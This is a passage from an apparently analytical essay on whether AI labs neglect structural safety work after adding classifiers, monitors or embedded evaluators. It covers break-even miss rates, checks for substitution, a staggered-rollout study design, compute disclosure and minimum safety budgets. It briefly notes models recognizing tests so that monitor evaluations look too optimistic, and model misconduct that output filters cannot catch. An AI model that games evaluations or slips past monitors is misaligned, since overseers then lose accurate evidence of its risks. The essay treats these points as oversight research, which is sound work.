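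Sagan explained how redundancy can fail but did not say how often it does. A lab could measure shirking by planting known dangerous cases. It would then compare how many a team catches when it thinks it is the last check with how many it catches when it thinks another team will look afterward.

### When substitution is still a gain

A lab can neglect structural work because it has added a filter and still be safer than before. Suppose its structural work misses 10 percent of harms, and it adds an independent filter that misses 20 percent. Together they miss 2 percent. If the lab then neglects its structural work, it is still safer than it was without the filter as long as that work misses less than 50 percent of harms.

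| | Structural work misses | Filter misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | | 10% |
| Filter, no neglect | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Filter, serious neglect | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Break-even | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Filter, worse neglect | 60% | 20% | 12% |

At 40 percent, displacement is clearly occurring and the lab loses three-quarters of the filter's expected benefit, but the public is still slightly safer than it was without the filter. Above 50 percent, the filter has made the public less safe.

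The break-even point is the original miss rate of the structural work divided by the filter's miss rate. If the structural work originally missed 10 percent of harms, a filter that misses half of all harms could make up for neglect only until the structural miss rate reached 20 percent. If both tend to miss the same cases, so that the filter misses 60 percent of the harms that get past the structural work, the break-even point falls to about 17 percent.

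Wider use reduces the benefit further. In the row with serious neglect, a 25 percent increase in use would bring total harms back to their old level.

An overall gain can also hide a loss on the danger that matters most. Suppose a lab faces 1,000 potential harms, of which 950 are misuse by customers and 50 are misconduct by the model that no output filter can detect. Structural work that misses 10 percent of each lets through 95 cases of misuse and 5 of misconduct. If the lab then adds a filter that stops 80 percent of the misuse that reaches it, but neglects structural work until the miss rate rises to 40 percent, misuse falls from 95 to 76, misconduct rises from 5 to 20, and the total falls from 100 to 96. The lab could truthfully report an improvement even though its models' misconduct had quadrupled. Labs should do this calculation separately for each kind of danger.

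### Checking a lab for substitution

The most direct check is to track a lab's other safety budgets after it adopts a safeguard. Dated public goals can help when the budgets are secret. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. It completed this goal in October, almost three months early.

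That was progress on a partial safeguard. If the company's alignment or security goals slipped in the same months, the company might have moved staff from that work to the safeguard. But a company sets its own goals and can revise them, and a missed date may only mean that the research was hard. Budget cuts are also weak evidence of substitution, because competition can cause them too.

One could detect risk compensation by comparing a lab's release plans from before and after a safeguard passed its tests. The best evidence would be a dated internal plan specifying how many people would get a model and when. The public record is occasionally good enough, as it was for Mythos Preview and Fable 5. But plans change for many reasons. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an outside analysis which found that Anthropic was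 developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. An observer who noticed only that new filters and faster development had arrived together could easily mistake one for the cause of the other. Labs may also write plans that assume the safeguard will work, and those plans wouldn't change when it passed its tests.

A lab can also ask whether its safety argument still holds if one layer fails completely. In the break-even example, serious neglect leaves the combined miss rate at 8 percent, which looks better than the original 10. If the filter fails, however, the miss rate is 40 percent, which makes the neglect obvious.

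Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) allows a rough version of this test because it separates its argument about misalignment into distinct claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior generally and is unknown to the company. Another is that if a model did have such misalignment, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A reader who doubts the first claim can see how much the argument then depends on the second, which is not very reassuring.

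The test can miss a problem that affects several claims at once. For example, the report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If so, tests of both a model's alignment and its monitors could give overly optimistic results. Failing the test for layered defense also doesn't prove displacement. The case for releasing Claude Fable 5 depends on its classifiers, but that may be because nobody has yet found a structural substitute.

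It also matters who can stop a release, who can overrule them, and whether anyone has ever refused a release that the company badly wanted. A lab that removed a reviewer's veto soon after installing a filter would deserve suspicion. A company can withdraw a promise it made to itself, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, so authority held by outsiders is stronger evidence. Even then, an unused veto is ambiguous, because the reviewers may have had no reason to use it or may have been afraid to.

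### A study that could identify displacement

These checks can reveal a suspicious pattern, but researchers would need a good comparison group to show that a safeguard caused it. Labs often introduce new tools to one team at a time, which could provide one. If some teams get a monitor in March and others in September, researchers can use the later teams to estimate what the earlier ones would have done without it.

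Suppose the early teams average 100 hours a week of structural work before they get the monitor in March and 80 afterward. Over the same period, the later teams, still without the monitor, go from 90 hours to 85. The early teams lost 20 hours, but 5 of those probably reflect something that affected everyone, such as a busy release season, so the estimated displacement is 15 hours a week. The estimate becomes more convincing if the later teams show a similar drop after they get the monitor in September.

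The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by about the same amount. Managers might give the monitor first to the teams with the most dangerous models, and those teams might have been about to expand their safety work anyway. Choosing the order at random would largely solve this. A lab shouldn't delay an urgent safeguard for the sake of a study, but if it can't equip every team at once, some teams will have to wait anyway.

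Several other things could spoil the result:

- **Anticipation.** Later teams may cut their structural work in July because they know the monitor is coming, which would hide part of the effect.
- **Transfers.** If researchers leave an early team for a later one, the early team loses hours and the later one gains them. The study would find a large effect although the lab as a whole had lost nothing.
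- **Slow responses.** Managers may wait for the next annual budget before they shrink a research group. Once every team has the monitor, there is no unexposed group left for comparison.
- **Small numbers.** With six teams, there are only 20 ways to choose which three go first. Even the most extreme result would have a 1 in 20 chance of arising from the draw alone. Twelve teams would allow 924 ways, but few labs have twelve comparable teams, so several labs might have to pool their data.

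Hours alone wouldn't show whether anyone was less safe. The researchers should also record how widely each team deployed its models, and measure how many planted failures its other protections caught with the monitor switched off. That would show whether structural protection had weakened, and how the loss compared with the break-even point.

A study comparing teams within labs would still miss company-wide effects. If a monitor satisfies regulators, or leads executives to spend less on safety everywhere, teams that adopted it early and teams that adopted it late will be affected alike, so comparing them won't reveal the effect. To detect it, researchers would need to compare companies or countries that adopted similar safeguards at different times, and those differ in many more ways than teams do.

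### Disclosing how labs use computing power

Dean and Larsen propose using audited compute totals to verify a slowdown, and these totals could also reveal some displacement. In their invented example of a fast-moving lab, capability research takes 64 percent of compute, customers take 19 percent, and safeguard classifiers and research that doesn't advance capability take 4 percent each. In their slower lab, classifiers and noncapability research each take 11 percent. If the classifiers' share grew while the share for noncapability research shrank, that would be a reason to look further.

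But Dean and Larsen expect an error of about 6 percent even with strong auditing. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than the entire 4 percent for research. They also argue that their basic method, without the stronger auditing, isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. For example, a company might use computing power it hasn't reported.

The proposal's project descriptions may be more useful for detecting displacement. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 noncapability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If alignment research fell from half of noncapability compute to a quarter, the number of alignment projects in the sample would fall from about 15 to 7 or 8. Readers would probably notice the drop over several disclosures, even if the noncapability total hadn't changed.

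Westover and Sheffield suggest that if auditors have too much trouble identifying narrow safety research, a simpler rule would be to count it as capability research. Labs would then have less room to cheat, but safety research would disappear from the published figures.

### Minimum shares for safety research

A government could go further and require labs to spend a minimum share on safety. A 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others, which Gan cites, would reserve at least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no such minimum.

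A legal minimum for safety spending could prevent crowding out by making it illegal to move the money elsewhere, but only if structural work has its own minimum. Suppose a lab uses 4 percent of its compute for filters and 4 percent for alignment research, and a new law requires 10 percent for "safety". The lab could comply by raising filters to 8 percent and cutting alignment research to 2 percent. It could also relabel capability research as safety research, which is easier when a safety test mostly measures general ability. Ren and colleagues found this was true of about half of the benchmarks they studied.

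In Gan's model, doubling the share of a lab's compute used for safety research from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, because some learning needs no dedicated compute and extra compute has diminishing returns for the rest.

In the model, the compute should come entirely from today's customers if customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's total compute once it had finished developing the technology. Below that threshold, some should also come from capability research.

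The 63.5 percent figure assumes that capability research starts with half of the compute. If research starts with more than 64 percent, it should contribute no matter how much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest its share could be that high, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so research alone may have been below 64 percent. The answer also depends on what we assume about how much customers value additional service, which nobody has measured well.

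In the model, a safety share that starts high and falls later reduces risk more than a fixed minimum, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. If the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, paid for by customers, reduces it to 57.7 percent. Starting at 25.8 percent and later dropping to 5 percent reduces it to 52.1 percent at the same cost to customers. A law could therefore set a higher minimum at the start, although critics of displacement might reasonably worry about a rule that lets a lab cut safety research later.

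The model assumes that a regulator can observe safety research, but in practice labs don't keep suitable records. According to Gan, Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool, and its 6 percent estimate relied on best-effort labels. Mislabeling may matter more than uncertainty about how well safety research works. In one comparison, not knowing whether safety work also advanced capability raised the probability of catastrophe by as much as 5.9 percentage points over what an informed regulator could achieve. When safety work didn't advance capability, other uncertainties about it raised the probability by at most 0.15 points.

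### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators who work within a lab could see much of what is missing from published figures, such as rejected proposals, staff transfers and old release plans. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential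 information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report found that redacted examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Redaction could be a bigger problem for evidence of displacement, such as budgets, staffing and release plans, because a company would want to keep these from its rivals. Evaluators could partly avoid this by publishing changes instead of amounts. For example, they might report that structural work on biological dangers had fallen by a third since the company introduced a filter, without saying how many people did the work.

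The agreed scope of an evaluation matters as much as the redactions in its report. An evaluator assigned to test a model for dangerous abilities may never see the alignment team's budget. A delay can also make a finding useless if the report appears after the model goes on sale.

Embedded evaluators are also a visible safeguard, so they could ease pressure on a lab just as a filter could. The risk is greatest if the public assumes evaluators can stop a release when they can only write about it. Their contracts could reduce this risk by requiring them to list in each report the records they couldn't see, say whether any redaction affected the conclusions, and name the person at the lab who can overrule a warning.
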